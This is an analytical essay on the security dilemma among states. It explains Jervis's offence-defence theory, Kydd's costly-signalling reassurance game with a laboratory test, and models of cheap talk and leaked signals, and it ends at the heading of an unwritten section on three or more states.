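# Can defensive technology and signalling resolve security dilemmas among more than two actors?

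## The security dilemma between two states and the effect of defensive arms

A security dilemma arises when the steps one actor takes to make itself safer make other actors less safe. A state that enlarges its army for fear of attack gives its neighbour a reason to fear attack. The neighbour arms in turn, and both can end up poorer and more frightened, although neither wanted anything the other had. Students of international politics use the idea to explain arms races, and some wars, between states that would all have preferred peace. They have also worked out that states can ease the dilemma by choosing arms that defend better than they attack and by acting in ways that show their aims are peaceful. Much of that theory concerns two states at a time.

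### Origin and meaning

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* (2022) still describes it much as he did: a state arms, puts its forces on alert or forms an alliance, other states feel less secure, and they respond in kind. Herz started from anarchy, which in this literature means that no government stands above the states to make and enforce law, so each must protect itself. Groups in that position gather power to escape the power of others, which gives the others cause to prepare for the worst.

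The historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar idea at about the same time. According to Booth and Wheeler's *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008), Herz saw a structure that forces groups to "kill or perish", whereas Butterfield saw a failure of imagination. In Butterfield's view, a government knows that it means no harm, cannot see how anyone could think otherwise, and so never understands the other side's fear. He saw no prospect of leaders overcoming this suspicion. Herz disagreed, according to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on Herz's thought.

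In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) developed the idea into a theory. He defines the dilemma as a situation in which much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less secure. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states seldom have such harmless means of protection. Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies, whatever Britain intended.

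In its pure form, the security dilemma involves two security-seeking states, which want to keep what they have and prefer mutual restraint to exploiting others. A greedy state would attack or exploit others even if it were safe. Telling the two types apart matters because they call for different responses. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, notes that the usual prescription against a greedy state is deterrence, through more military strength and a show of resolve, but that the answer to an insecure state is less simple.

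Governments have erred in both directions. In 1949 the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that the treaty founding NATO was aimed only at armed aggression, and that a nation which felt threatened by it had a guilty conscience. If fear is taken as evidence of bad intent, a frightened Soviet Union looks the same as an aggressive one. Britain made the opposite mistake in the 1930s. Jervis argues that the British, with the First World War in mind, believed Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, and conciliated him.

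### Two games

Jervis sets out the problem with two games. In each, a player either cooperates by not arming or defects by arming. In the tables below, 4 is a player's best outcome and 1 is its worst, and player A's number comes first.

The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one runs after a rabbit, that hunter gets the rabbit and the others get nothing.

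| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma the two best outcomes change places, so that each player would most like to defect while the other cooperates.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Cooperation can fail in the stag hunt even though neither player has a motive to cheat a partner who cooperates. If the payoffs are amounts, not just ranks, and *p* is A's estimate of the chance that B will cooperate, then cooperating is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, or 1 + 3*p*. Defecting is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff only if *p* is above one half. A government that puts the chance at 40 per cent will therefore arm, even though neither state wants anything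 the other has.

That much doubt arises easily. B may have misunderstood the situation or may lack self-control, and voicing suspicion of B makes B more suspicious in return. Unlike the hunters, states also worry that a government that is content today cannot bind its successors.

Trust does not help in a prisoner's dilemma if the players meet only once, because A scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whether B cooperates (4 against 3) or defects (2 against 1). Jervis argues that indefinite repetition changes this by making the game close to a stag hunt, since each player would then give up the power to defect if the other gave it up too.

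Fear can also turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, points out that a state without greed may see value in expanding if it thinks its rival is greedy, because gaining territory or weakening the rival would make it safer. It then prefers exploiting the rival to mutual restraint, as a greedy state would.

Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 that gives one state's view of such a ranking. Britain and Russia were each considering a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum's author argued that if Britain alone built one, it would gain "a considerable defensive advantage at considerable financial cost". If Russia alone built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel and Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving its position.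 He recommended building. He never mentioned the outcome in which neither country built, which is the top left cell of both tables. He also called a British railway defensive and a Russian one offensive, though both would have run to the same place.

Jervis thinks that, of the four payoffs, the payoff for cooperating alone contributes most to the dilemma. The stag hunt table supports this, because changing that payoff changes how sure A must be of B's cooperation, even when neither side's intentions change. If the payoff rises from 1 to 1.8, a state caught disarmed suffers only a little, and A will cooperate if it thinks B is more than about 17 per cent likely to cooperate. If it falls to −4, being caught disarmed is a catastrophe, and A needs to be about 86 per cent sure.

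A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see rather than react to the first ambiguous sign of trouble. Americans who opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, for example, reasoned that the United States had enough margin to catch up even if the Soviet Union got ahead. The programme's advocates assigned a lower payoff to that outcome because they thought a Soviet lead would mean almost certain catastrophe.

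### How cheap defence settles an arms race

Defensive arms affect the payoffs in that cell, and Jervis asks two questions about them. The first is how much defensive effort is needed to stop a given amount of attacking effort, which is the offence-defence balance. The second is whether outsiders can tell defensive arms from offensive ones, which is distinguishability.

The balance between offence and defence has a peacetime side and a wartime side. In peacetime, it depends on whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces able to attack. Suppose it can spend less. If state A builds up its forces, state B still becomes less safe, but B can return to its earlier level of safety with a smaller addition. That addition worries A less than A's build-up worried B, and A responds with a still smaller one.

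Jervis makes the argument in words, but illustrative numbers make the steps easier to see. Let *k* be the number of units of arms a state must add to offset one new unit on the other side, and suppose state A begins by adding 100 units.

| Value of *k* | A adds | B answers | A answers | B answers | A answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
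| 1.5 | 100 | 150 | 225 | 337.5 | 506.25 |

When *k* is one half, each step is half the size of the one before, and the race slows to a stop, with A adding about 133 units in total and B about 67. For any *k* below 1, A's total is 100/(1 − *k*²) and B's is 100*k*/(1 − *k*²), both finite. If *k* is 1, the steps stay the same size, and if it is above 1, they grow until one state runs out of money. These results don't require either state to trust the other or know what it wants.

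When the race with *k* at one half ends, B is as safe as it was at the start and A has the extra safety it wanted. Both have paid for arms, but neither is less safe than before. Glaser finds that the account of action and reaction in an earlier book by Jervis shows why a state ends up less safe than it was just after its own build-up, but not why it should be less safe than before the build-up began.

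Changed beliefs can account for the missing loss, but the change also needs explaining. If greedy and fearful states would both build the same arms, seeing those arms should not change B's opinion of A. Glaser credits the political scientist Andrew Kydd with the answer that B's opinion will fall if B thinks A might already feel safe, because a state that feels safe and still builds arms looks greedy. A spiral of hostility can then start between two states that want only security. Acheson's reasoning about the NATO treaty fits this pattern, except that he seemed to have no doubt that the Soviet side knew it was safe.

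In a crisis, each state must decide whether to strike or wait. When attack has the advantage, a state that expects war does best to strike first, and it knows that its rival has made the same calculation. Jervis compares this situation to that of a policeman in a dark alley facing a suspect who seems to hold a weapon. When defence has the advantage, an early attack wastes forces that would be more useful behind fortifications. Both states can then fortify at the same time without either making the other more likely to attack.

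### Arms that cannot attack

A low *k* reduces B's response to a build-up by A but does not eliminate it. If A's new arms are clearly useless for attack, B has no reason to respond. Jervis therefore argues that an advantage for defence can ease the security dilemma, and that a clear distinction between offensive and defensive arms nearly abolishes it.

Jervis defines a purely defensive weapon as one that can keep an enemy out of one's territory without being able to enter the enemy's. Fixed fortifications meet this test. So did Russia's choice of a broader railway gauge than its neighbours', which hindered an invader's supply trains, though it also hindered Russia's own when its armies advanced abroad. The more mobile a weapon is, the less clearly it passes. Short-range anti-aircraft missiles look defensive because they can only be used once enemy planes arrive, but Egypt could not have attacked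 Israel in 1973 without them to cover the battlefield. Booth and Wheeler report that strategists generally doubt the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, because defences can be vital to an attack when their owner also has offensive weapons. Russian and Chinese planners have viewed American missile defences this way.

Jervis grants that almost every weapon has some use in attack, but he argues that a rival's concern is whether a state's forces taken together could threaten it. A state with a line of forts, fixed guns and a small army to man them could not, whatever its government intended. A visible difference between attacking and defensive forces also gives warning, because an aggressor must build attacking forces before it can use them. It lets peaceful states recognise one another too, which makes restraint in buying arms one form of costly signal.

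Even a security-seeking state may want offensive arms. Defence may cost too much, or the state may need to retake ground lost in the first weeks of a war. It may also need to carry the war into enemy territory to get the enemy to make peace.

Two states can sometimes use a treaty to make their forces more useful for defence than for attack. This was difficult for the United States and Japan in the Pacific, because an American fleet able to protect the Philippines could also threaten the Japanese home islands. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, except Hawaii. Japan's fleet could then beat the American one only close to home, where the American fleet would arrive after crossing an ocean without protected bases. The arrangement was imperfect, since Japan could still have taken the Philippines.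 In Jervis's view, the two countries' needs became impossible to reconcile in 1941, when Japan also wanted Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, because a secure American base in the Philippines would have let the United States cut the shipping routes to them.

Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". No state can keep out a large nuclear attack, so each relies on being able to retaliate after one. Jervis counts this ability as equivalent to an advantage for defence because it is fairly cheap, both sides can have it at once, and neither gains by shooting first. Anything that threatens the other side's ability to retaliate then counts as offensive, including shelters and missile defences for cities. Missiles on submarines do well on both of his measures. They are hard to find, and they are not suited to destroying the other side's submarine missiles, so each state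 can build as many as it likes without the other having to respond.

### The four worlds

Putting the two variables together gives four kinds of world.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Security-seeking states behave like aggressors. | A security dilemma remains, but both states may be able to feel safe. |
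| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Aggressors give warning. | Doubly stable. |

Europe before 1914 came nearest to the doubly dangerous world because its leaders wrongly believed that attackers had the advantage. They had watched Bismarck win short, cheap wars and expected future wars to be similar. They armed fast, and once war looked likely they raced to mobilise. When war came, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that the prewar decade would have been doubly stable if governments had understood the weapons they already had. In the nuclear version of the doubly dangerous world, each side would rely on vulnerable missiles with several warheads apiece, since one such missile can destroy several of the enemy's on the ground.

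He judges that most of history belongs in the top right cell. Attacking is usually harder than defending, but states supplement fortifications with armies and mobile guns, which can also support an invasion. Here a state can learn something about its rival's intentions from how much the rival spends, but not from what it buys. It may misread that spending, because a frightened state also spends heavily.

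In the bottom left cell of Jervis's table, states can choose purely defensive forces that do not alarm others, but these are expensive for what they achieve. His example is a pair of nuclear powers that rely on submarines when submarine-hunting techniques are very effective. A state could show its good intentions by not hunting its rival's submarines. Jervis doubts that many states would refrain, because a government that knows it would never exploit the advantage tends to assume that its rival knows this too.

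### Does the dilemma ever let up?

Structural realists hold that anarchy itself makes states compete, and some of them deny that Jervis's variables offer a way out. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the security dilemma, that it almost always makes them compete for the means to security, and that structural realism explains this better than theories of offence and defence do. Rosato (2014) had earlier argued, in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, that states cannot reliably judge each other's intentions from domestic character or behaviour. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, likewise calls great-power competition endemic and traces it over 226 years.

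Glaser had answered this argument long before, in a 1997 article. He accepts that anarchy is constant but denies that the security dilemma is therefore always equally severe. How attractive competition looks, how safe a state can hope to be and how likely war is can all vary greatly with the offence-defence balance and with how easily offensive arms can be distinguished from defensive ones. *The Best Defense*, a review in The National Interest of an earlier book by Mearsheimer, describes the corresponding view of the so-called defensive realists, that every state could in principle be safe without a world government if geography, technology or social organisation favoured the defence.

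The disagreement is therefore about whether the offense-defense balance shifts enough to change what great powers do. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that it does, and that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. But Glaser reports in a footnote a finding by the political scientist James Fearon that, over broad historical periods, the frequency of war has varied in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts.

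A long record of competition between great powers does not settle whether defensive arms ease the security dilemma. Jervis places most of history in a world where offensive and defensive arms look alike and the dilemma persists, so he too would expect great powers to keep competing, though less fiercely when defence is strong. The difficulty of reading intentions does not affect the calculation that the arms race shrinks, because B responds to what A could do with its new arms, whatever A intends. That difficulty is a stronger objection to the hope that peaceful states will recognise each other by the weapons they choose.

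### Is more defence always better?

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe raise a different challenge in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, which accepts the offence-defence balance and models it formally. In the model, two identical states choose how much of their income to spend on arms and then whether to attack. If there is a war, the loser disappears and gets nothing from then on, while the winner takes everything and never has to buy arms again. An attacker with arms *a* beats a defender with arms *d* with probability *ma*/(*ma* + *d*). Offensive advantage, *m*, is the ratio of defending to attacking forces at which the odds are even. With equal forces, the attacker's chance of winning is one quarter when *m* is one third, one half when *m* is 1, and three quarters when *m* is 3.

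With arms levels fixed, the model's results match Jervis's argument. Suppose that a state does better by leaving a peaceful neighbour alone than by attacking it. If defence has the advantage (*m* below 1), not attacking is each state's best choice whatever the other does, and peace is the only stable outcome. If offence has the advantage, the states are in a stag hunt. Peace is stable, but so is a war in which both attack at once, because a state that expects an attack does better by attacking than by defending. Both states know everything about each other in this version, so war can start without secret greed if each expects the other to attack.

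When states choose their own arms, a rising *m* makes both worse off while peace holds, because each must spend more to deter the other. Eventually no level of arms they can afford deters attack, and they fight. From then on, once offence has the advantage, further increases in *m* surprisingly raise the two states' total welfare, because they spend less of their income on the war. They spend less because extra arms add less to the chance of winning when the outcome depends mainly on who attacks. At equal force levels, a small percentage increase in arms raises the chance of winning in proportion to *m*/(*m* + 1)², which is 0.25 when *m* is 1, about 0.19 when *m* is 3, and 0.09 when *m* is 9.

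Wars also get shorter as offensive advantage (*m*) grows. Bressler and colleagues model a war as a series of operations, each of which ends in stalemate with probability 1/(*m* + 1), so the expected number of operations is two when *m* is 1 and about 1.1 when *m* is 9. Welfare follows a U shape as offensive advantage grows, with strong defence best, strong offence second and the middle worst. Their historical cases include the unification of China, where Qin, helped by better siege engines and a large permanent army, conquered its rivals in nine years after more than two centuries of war.

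Jervis had noticed the same quick and decisive wars but considered them a danger, because easy victory tempts states to fight. Bressler and colleagues count the losses such wars avoid as a benefit, but how large that benefit looks depends on how they measure welfare. They add up the welfare of both states, even when one has been conquered and no longer exists, and much of the gain comes from the peace that follows conquest. In the stag hunt, where peace and mutual attack are both stable, they assume that the states achieve peace, so their welfare curve leaves out the harm that fear does.

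They caution that governments have often expected a swift war and got years of attrition, as Japan did in Korea in 1592 and Germany did in the Soviet Union in 1941. They add that voluntary federation would bring the benefits of unity without the fighting. If war is so destructive that even certain victory is not worth having, neither state attacks at any value of *m* and the U disappears. They think nuclear weapons may now have made war that destructive for many countries.

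Strong defence is still the best case in their model, as it is in Jervis's, but in their model not every step towards defence is an improvement. Two states that start with offence at a large advantage could move only part of the way towards defence and end up with heavier arms and longer wars.

### What the two-state result assumes

Cheap defence lets two states be safe together only if both are security-seeking and they are roughly equal in size. Very strong defences will stop a greedy state too, but peace then depends on the defences, and the greedy state will look for ways round them, as Germany did with its fast armoured offensives after 1939. Size matters because a defender that needs half a unit to stop one attacking unit can hold off a rival with at most twice its forces.

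For defensive arms to resolve the security dilemma between two states, both states' demands for security have to be reasonable. In 1920 the General Board of the United States Navy declared that a nation must either advance or fall back in its world position, and two states that both believe this cannot both be satisfied, whatever their weapons. Both states also have to be protecting only their own territory, because a state with distant possessions or promises to keep may need forces that can attack. Finally, defence has to be easier than attack for both states, and both governments have to believe that it is, which governments in 1914 did not.

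Finally, there must be only two states. In the arms race above, A considers only B's forces and B only A's. Bressler and colleagues also leave out any state that might join the weaker or the stronger side. Jervis argues that for states to be secure together, it is almost necessary that each can expect allies and need fear only a few enemies at once. He gives examples of states with several rivals that could expect neither.

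## How one state can show another that it is peaceful

Defensive arms ease the security dilemma by limiting what two states can do to each other. A state can also ease it through reassurance, using signals to convince the other that their aims are compatible. A promise of peace is seldom enough, because a greedy state would make the same promise. The theory of reassurance therefore concerns costly signals, which are acts that a greedy state would be less willing to perform.

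### The reassurance game

The best-known model of such signals comes from Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). Its central result is that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if such states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd developed the model in a 2005 book, and *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets it out with these payoffs.

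| Outcome | Payoff to A if A is security-seeking | Payoff to A if A is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| A cooperates, B defects | −1 | −1 |

A security-seeking state has the preferences of a stag hunt player, and a greedy state has those of a prisoner's dilemma player. Both lose equally by cooperating alone. They differ only in how they would treat a partner who cooperates, since the security-seeking state would cooperate in return while the greedy state would defect.

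Each state knows its own type but not the other's. It has a prior belief, *t*, that the other is security-seeking, and Kydd calls this belief trust. The two states play twice. A number α multiplies all the payoffs in the first round, which sets how much is at stake compared with the second. Both states choose at the same time, see what the other did, revise their beliefs and play again for the full payoffs.

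In the second round, a greedy state defects whatever it believes, while a security-seeking state cooperates only if its trust is above one half. So if trust starts at one third, a single meeting ends in mutual defection even when both states want peace.

An earlier round can change that. Suppose α is 1, and each security-seeking state plans to cooperate in the first round and to cooperate in the second only if its partner cooperated in the first. If A and B are both security-seeking, A gains 3 by cooperating in the first round. It earns 2 instead of 1 in that round, and it keeps the 2 from the second round that it would lose if B thought it was greedy. If B is greedy, A loses 1. With trust at one third, the expected gain is 1 and the expected loss is two thirds, so A cooperates.

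A greedy A faces the same loss but has less to gain. If it cooperates with a security-seeking B, it gives up 1 in the first round and can then cheat B for 2 in the second, a net gain of 1. At these odds, its expected gain is one third and its expected loss is two thirds, so it defects. Cooperation in the first round is therefore proof of peaceful aims.

More generally, a security-seeking state makes the gesture if *t*(2 + α) is greater than (1 − *t*)α. A greedy state refuses if *t*(2 − α) is less than (1 − *t*)α. When trust is below one half, both conditions hold for any α between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

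| Prior trust | Greedy states refuse if α is above | Security-seeking states accept if α is below |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The range of gesture sizes that would work becomes very narrow when trust is low, but it never closes completely. This is why Kydd could write that security-seeking states can come to cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", though they have to start with something smaller. At 5 per cent trust, a government would need to pick a gesture worth between 10 and 11 per cent of the later agreement, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure that.

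No state dares to cooperate first if the stakes are too high. If they are too low, greedy states also cooperate, at least some of the time, to cheat on something bigger later. In that case, a gesture can still give some information about whether a state is peaceful, and the other state can calculate how much using Bayes' rule.

Suppose that 100 of 300 states are security-seeking and 200 are greedy, so that trust starts at one third. If 80 of the security-seeking states make a certain gesture and 40 of the greedy ones copy it, an observer's trust in a state that makes it should rise to 80/120, or 67 per cent, which is enough for cooperation. Trust in a state that does not make the gesture falls to 20/180, or 11 per cent, even though that state may only be frightened. If the gesture is easier to make and 100 greedy states copy it, trust in a state that makes it rises only to 80/180, or 44 per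 cent, which is not enough for cooperation.

Kydd applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who took steps to disengage from Europe that an expansionist leader would have been unlikely to take.

### The game in a laboratory

Yoder and Haynes paid 321 people, almost all undergraduates, to play this game at Purdue University, and collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. In each game they paired two players at random, told each player their own type, and told both that the other had a one-third, one-half or two-thirds chance of being security-seeking. They also varied α between 0.2 and 2. In the second round, a security-seeking player could earn $1 from mutual cooperation, 67 cents by cheating a cooperator, 33 cents from mutual defection and nothing by cooperating alone. A greedy player could instead earn $1 by cheating a cooperator and 67 cents from mutual cooperation,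 with the other amounts unchanged. Between the rounds, players guessed their partner's type, earning 50 cents if they were right, and said how sure they were.

The players responded to the stakes as Kydd's theory predicts. Security-seeking players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Players also trusted a partner more when the partner had cooperated at higher stakes. Pairs of security-seeking players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes had been moderate.

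But the players cooperated much less than the theory predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, it predicts that every pair of security-seeking players will cooperate in the second round. Across all levels of trust, the highest cooperation rate at any α was just over 40 per cent. When trust started at one third, 60 to 80 per cent of these pairs failed to cooperate even at middling stakes.

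The failures at high trust are harder to explain. When the chance of a peaceful partner is two thirds, a security-seeking player should cooperate even without a signal, yet the best rate was 54 per cent. Across the conditions in which cooperating first was the better choice for them, security-seeking players defected 43.4 per cent of the time. This cost them money. With high trust and α at 0.6, for instance, cooperating first was worth 91 cents on average, while defecting was worth 65.

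Some of these players may simply have disliked risk, but they also judged their partners differently. After seeing a partner cooperate, players who had defected raised their trust by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 25 points for players who had cooperated. The defectors guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the cooperators.

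Offensive realists hold that anarchy forces states to assume the worst about each other. Yoder and Haynes conclude that rational states don't have to do this, but that some people may. Many of their players took the risk, which suggests that worst-case thinking depends more on the person than on the situation.

The experiment is weak evidence of how often governments would cooperate, because the players were students competing for a dollar. Experienced officials might reason better, though many of the students were economics majors and probably understood the incentives well. The experiment is better evidence of how signalling works, because people who had never heard of the theory still read costly gestures as more sincere. But the experimenters chose the stakes and told everyone the odds, whereas governments have to find a suitable gesture for themselves.

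### Why a suitable gesture may be missing

A state can show peaceful aims through military restraint, but restraint often leaves it easier to attack. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that reassurance is no easier when defence has the advantage. Greedy states then have good reason to buy defensive arms too, so buying them reveals little about a state's motives, and a peaceful state must make large concessions to show that it is different. Montgomery finds that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive arms are distinguishable and neither offence nor defence has the advantage. His cases are the Anglo-German naval race, Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms control policies.

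This goes against Jervis's hope that peaceful states would recognise each other by the weapons they buy. It also means the two remedies for the security dilemma partly work against each other, since strong defence makes states safer but their choice of arms less informative. Between two states, the lost information may not matter much, because states behind strong defences have less need to trust each other. It would matter if defence later lost its advantage and they had learned nothing about each other by then.

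In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) identified three barriers to reassurance by comparing it with coercive bargaining, in which a state tries to show how hard it would fight for something in dispute. Scholars mostly agree that states can show this, but they disagree about whether states can show that they are peaceful.

Shifts in power are one barrier to showing peaceful intent. A rising state with greedy aims has a strong reason to behave well while it is weak, because an early provocation could bring opposition that stops its rise. In the early 2000s China had not yet shown any significant wish to overturn the existing order, but American observers knew that an ambitious China would have behaved in the same way, and the United States hedged against that possibility. In Kydd's game, growing power raises the stakes of the second round relative to the first, which lowers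 α towards the range where greedy states imitate peaceful ones. In bargaining, by contrast, others have reason to believe a rising state, because if it is willing to fight today it will be even more willing when it is stronger.

Reassuring a rival also tends to leave an honest state worse off. A leader who publicly vows to defend an island is punished only for backing down, so a determined leader loses nothing by making the vow. But a state that tries to show it is peaceful by cutting its army or passing up territory it could easily take becomes weaker against its rival and any third party, even if it is sincere. An arms treaty is convincing only if it favours the other side, because a greedy state would gladly sign one that favoured itself. Public vows of peace are less binding than threats, since voters are more likely to punish a leader for weakness than for breaking a promise to a rival.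 Yoder agrees with Montgomery that a peaceful state loses nothing by buying only defensive arms if they are cheaper than offensive arms and can be told apart from them, but that all except the greediest states might do the same.

Some gestures avoid much of this risk because what the sender gains or loses depends little on what its rival does. Between 1985 and 1987 Gorbachev released dissidents from internal exile and eased emigration for persecuted Soviet Jews. This raised Western trust in Soviet intentions without weakening Soviet defences.

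The third barrier is doubt about which issue motivates a state's behaviour. China may want control of the South China Sea for its natural resources, for regional military power, for command of shipping routes or for reasons of national identity. The United States has much more to fear from some of these motives than from others. A state with wide ambitions will claim to have narrow ones, as Nazi Germany did when it said it only wanted to reunite ethnic Germans. Rivals can also mistake narrow ambitions for wide ones. In the late nineteenth century the United States quarrelled with Britain over matters in the Western Hemisphere that Americans cared about far more than the British did. Once these were settled in America's favour, the two countries' wider aims turned out to be largely compatible.

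Yoder thinks reassurance is still possible despite these barriers. A declining state could apply a limited amount of containment whatever its rising rival does, so that the rival gains less by pretending to be peaceful. It could also withdraw from a region and watch what the rising state does with its new freedom. Both tests have drawbacks for the declining state, and withdrawal could do it serious harm if the rival turns out to be greedy.

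### Talk that costs nothing

Diplomats might be able to talk two peaceful states into cooperating when costly gestures are hard to find, but talk often fails in the model in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013). The states in this model are unsure about the offence-defence balance, not about each other's greed. They are in a stag hunt if defence has the advantage and a prisoner's dilemma if offence does. Each state has its own estimate of the balance, which may be very accurate but still differ slightly from the other's.

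Small differences between states' estimates are enough to prevent cooperation. Suppose that a positive estimate means defence has the advantage, and that each state thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere within one unit of its own. Suppose also that a state will cooperate only if it is at least 75 per cent sure that the other will.

A state with an estimate below −1 is certain that offence has the advantage, so it defects. A state with an estimate between −1 and −0.5 thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that the other's estimate is below −1, so it also defects. Since all states with estimates below −0.5 defect, the same reasoning leads those with estimates below 0 to defect, then those with estimates below 0.5, and so on without limit. Even a state with an estimate of 50 defects, although it is certain that the game is a stag hunt and certain that the other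 state is certain of this too.

The argument holds only if a state needs better than even odds that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself. A state needs such odds when it would lose more by cooperating alone than it would gain by returning cooperation. If worse than even odds are enough, the chain of reasoning fails and the states may cooperate. Acharya and Ramsay regard the chain as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about what their counterparts think of them, not as reasoning that leaders really follow.

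Talk does not help because a state that intends to defect still wants the other to cooperate, so it sends the same friendly message as any other state. Acharya and Ramsay prove for two versions of the model that there is no cooperation when only one state can speak, even if it can choose from any finite number of messages. If both can speak and each has two possible messages, there is still no cooperation when the gain from reciprocating it is small enough. The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström had found in 2004 that talk could help when states were unsure of each other's costs of arming.

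Acharya and Ramsay do not have a general result about talk. They think their model fits the outbreak of the First World War better than that of the Second, and they suspect that costly signals would often succeed where talk fails. Yoder and Haynes likewise point out that a result about talk alone does not refute Kydd. They are right, but Acharya and Ramsay's model shows a limit on reassurance of any kind. A gesture that proves peaceful aims may do little for states that already believe each other's aims are peaceful but fear what the weapons make possible. An estimate of the balance that both states accepted, and that each knew the other accepted, would help them more.

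### When a private signal leaks

In the models so far, only two states see a signal. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) examines what happens when a private signal may become public. In its model, two groups meet over many generations. Each group is either normal, and prefers peace if it expects peace, or bad, and always fights. Every encounter pairs an older person from one group with a younger person from the other. The older person remembers only whether an earlier opponent seemed to attack, and this memory may be wrong. Before the two act, the older person can send a private message of reassurance, but sending it lowers their own payoff.

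Gyarmathy and Lukyanov report that normal senders pay to send the message only after an alarming memory, and that bad senders copy them just often enough to leave the receiver undecided. Private reassurance makes conflict between normal groups less likely to start, but does not shorten one that has started. Such a conflict ends only when somebody mistakes an attack for peace. If people make that mistake 10 per cent of the time, the average conflict lasts ten periods.

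Parts of this argument are flawed. The proof requires that senders with a good memory gain less from the message than senders with an alarming one. By the paper's own formula they gain more, because they think the other group is more likely to be normal. Also, when the message takes few resources to send, normal senders send it and attack anyway, yet receivers sometimes respond with peace, which no receiver who understood the senders would do. The claim about how long conflicts last relies on this case, so it is not well supported.

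Suppose a costly message leaks, and the public also learns what happened next. If peace followed, later generations may expect peace and keep it for good, which Gyarmathy and Lukyanov call a peace trap. If fighting followed, they may distrust each other for good, which is a conflict trap. Both traps can exist however small the chance of a leak, because in a stag hunt peace and conflict each sustain themselves once everyone expects them, and everyone can base their expectations on the public record.

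Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore recommend public pledges where institutions or audiences are likely to treat one success as a reason to keep cooperating. In other cases they prefer private channels, because a public failure can make later offers less believable. Their model cannot predict which trap a given pair of groups will fall into, since both are possible under the same conditions.

### Seeing intentions and seeing capabilities

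A state's capabilities are what its forces could do, and its intentions are what it would choose to do with them. Inspectors can count missiles, but the count doesn't show whether the owner is greedy or afraid. When defence is cheap, an arms race dies down even if each state sees only the other's capabilities. In Kydd's game, each state needs to know the other's intentions and can only infer them from the other's actions.

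A troop cut reduces what a state can do now. It is also evidence of what the state wants, if a greedy state would have refused to make the same cut. The reduction in capability lasts only until the state rearms, but the evidence remains useful for as long as the state's aims stay the same.

A clearer view of capabilities can also reduce how much trust a state needs. With the payoffs in Kydd's game, a state loses 1 if it cooperates alone, and should cooperate only if it is at least 50 per cent sure that its partner will too. If inspectors would reveal cheating early enough to halve that loss, the state would need to be only 33 per cent sure, even if it had learned nothing new about its partner's intentions.

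Yoder and Haynes write that if states could see each other's intentions perfectly, peaceful states could cooperate without risking exploitation, and competition would remain only where aims really clashed. Peaceful states would no longer need to make sacrifices to prove their intentions. Some states with conflicting aims might still fight.

To cooperate, two peaceful states would each need to know not only that the other is peaceful but also that the other has seen its own peaceful aims, because each cooperates only if it expects the other to. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, states can be certain that both are trustworthy and still defect, and in Bressler and colleagues' model, fully informed states can still go to war.

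Intentions can also change, so even perfect knowledge of a peaceful state's current intentions would not show what its next government will want. Such knowledge would still expose a greedy state that was behaving well only until it grew stronger, which would remove much of the difficulty that Yoder finds in judging a rising power.

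## Why defensive advantage may fall short with three or more states

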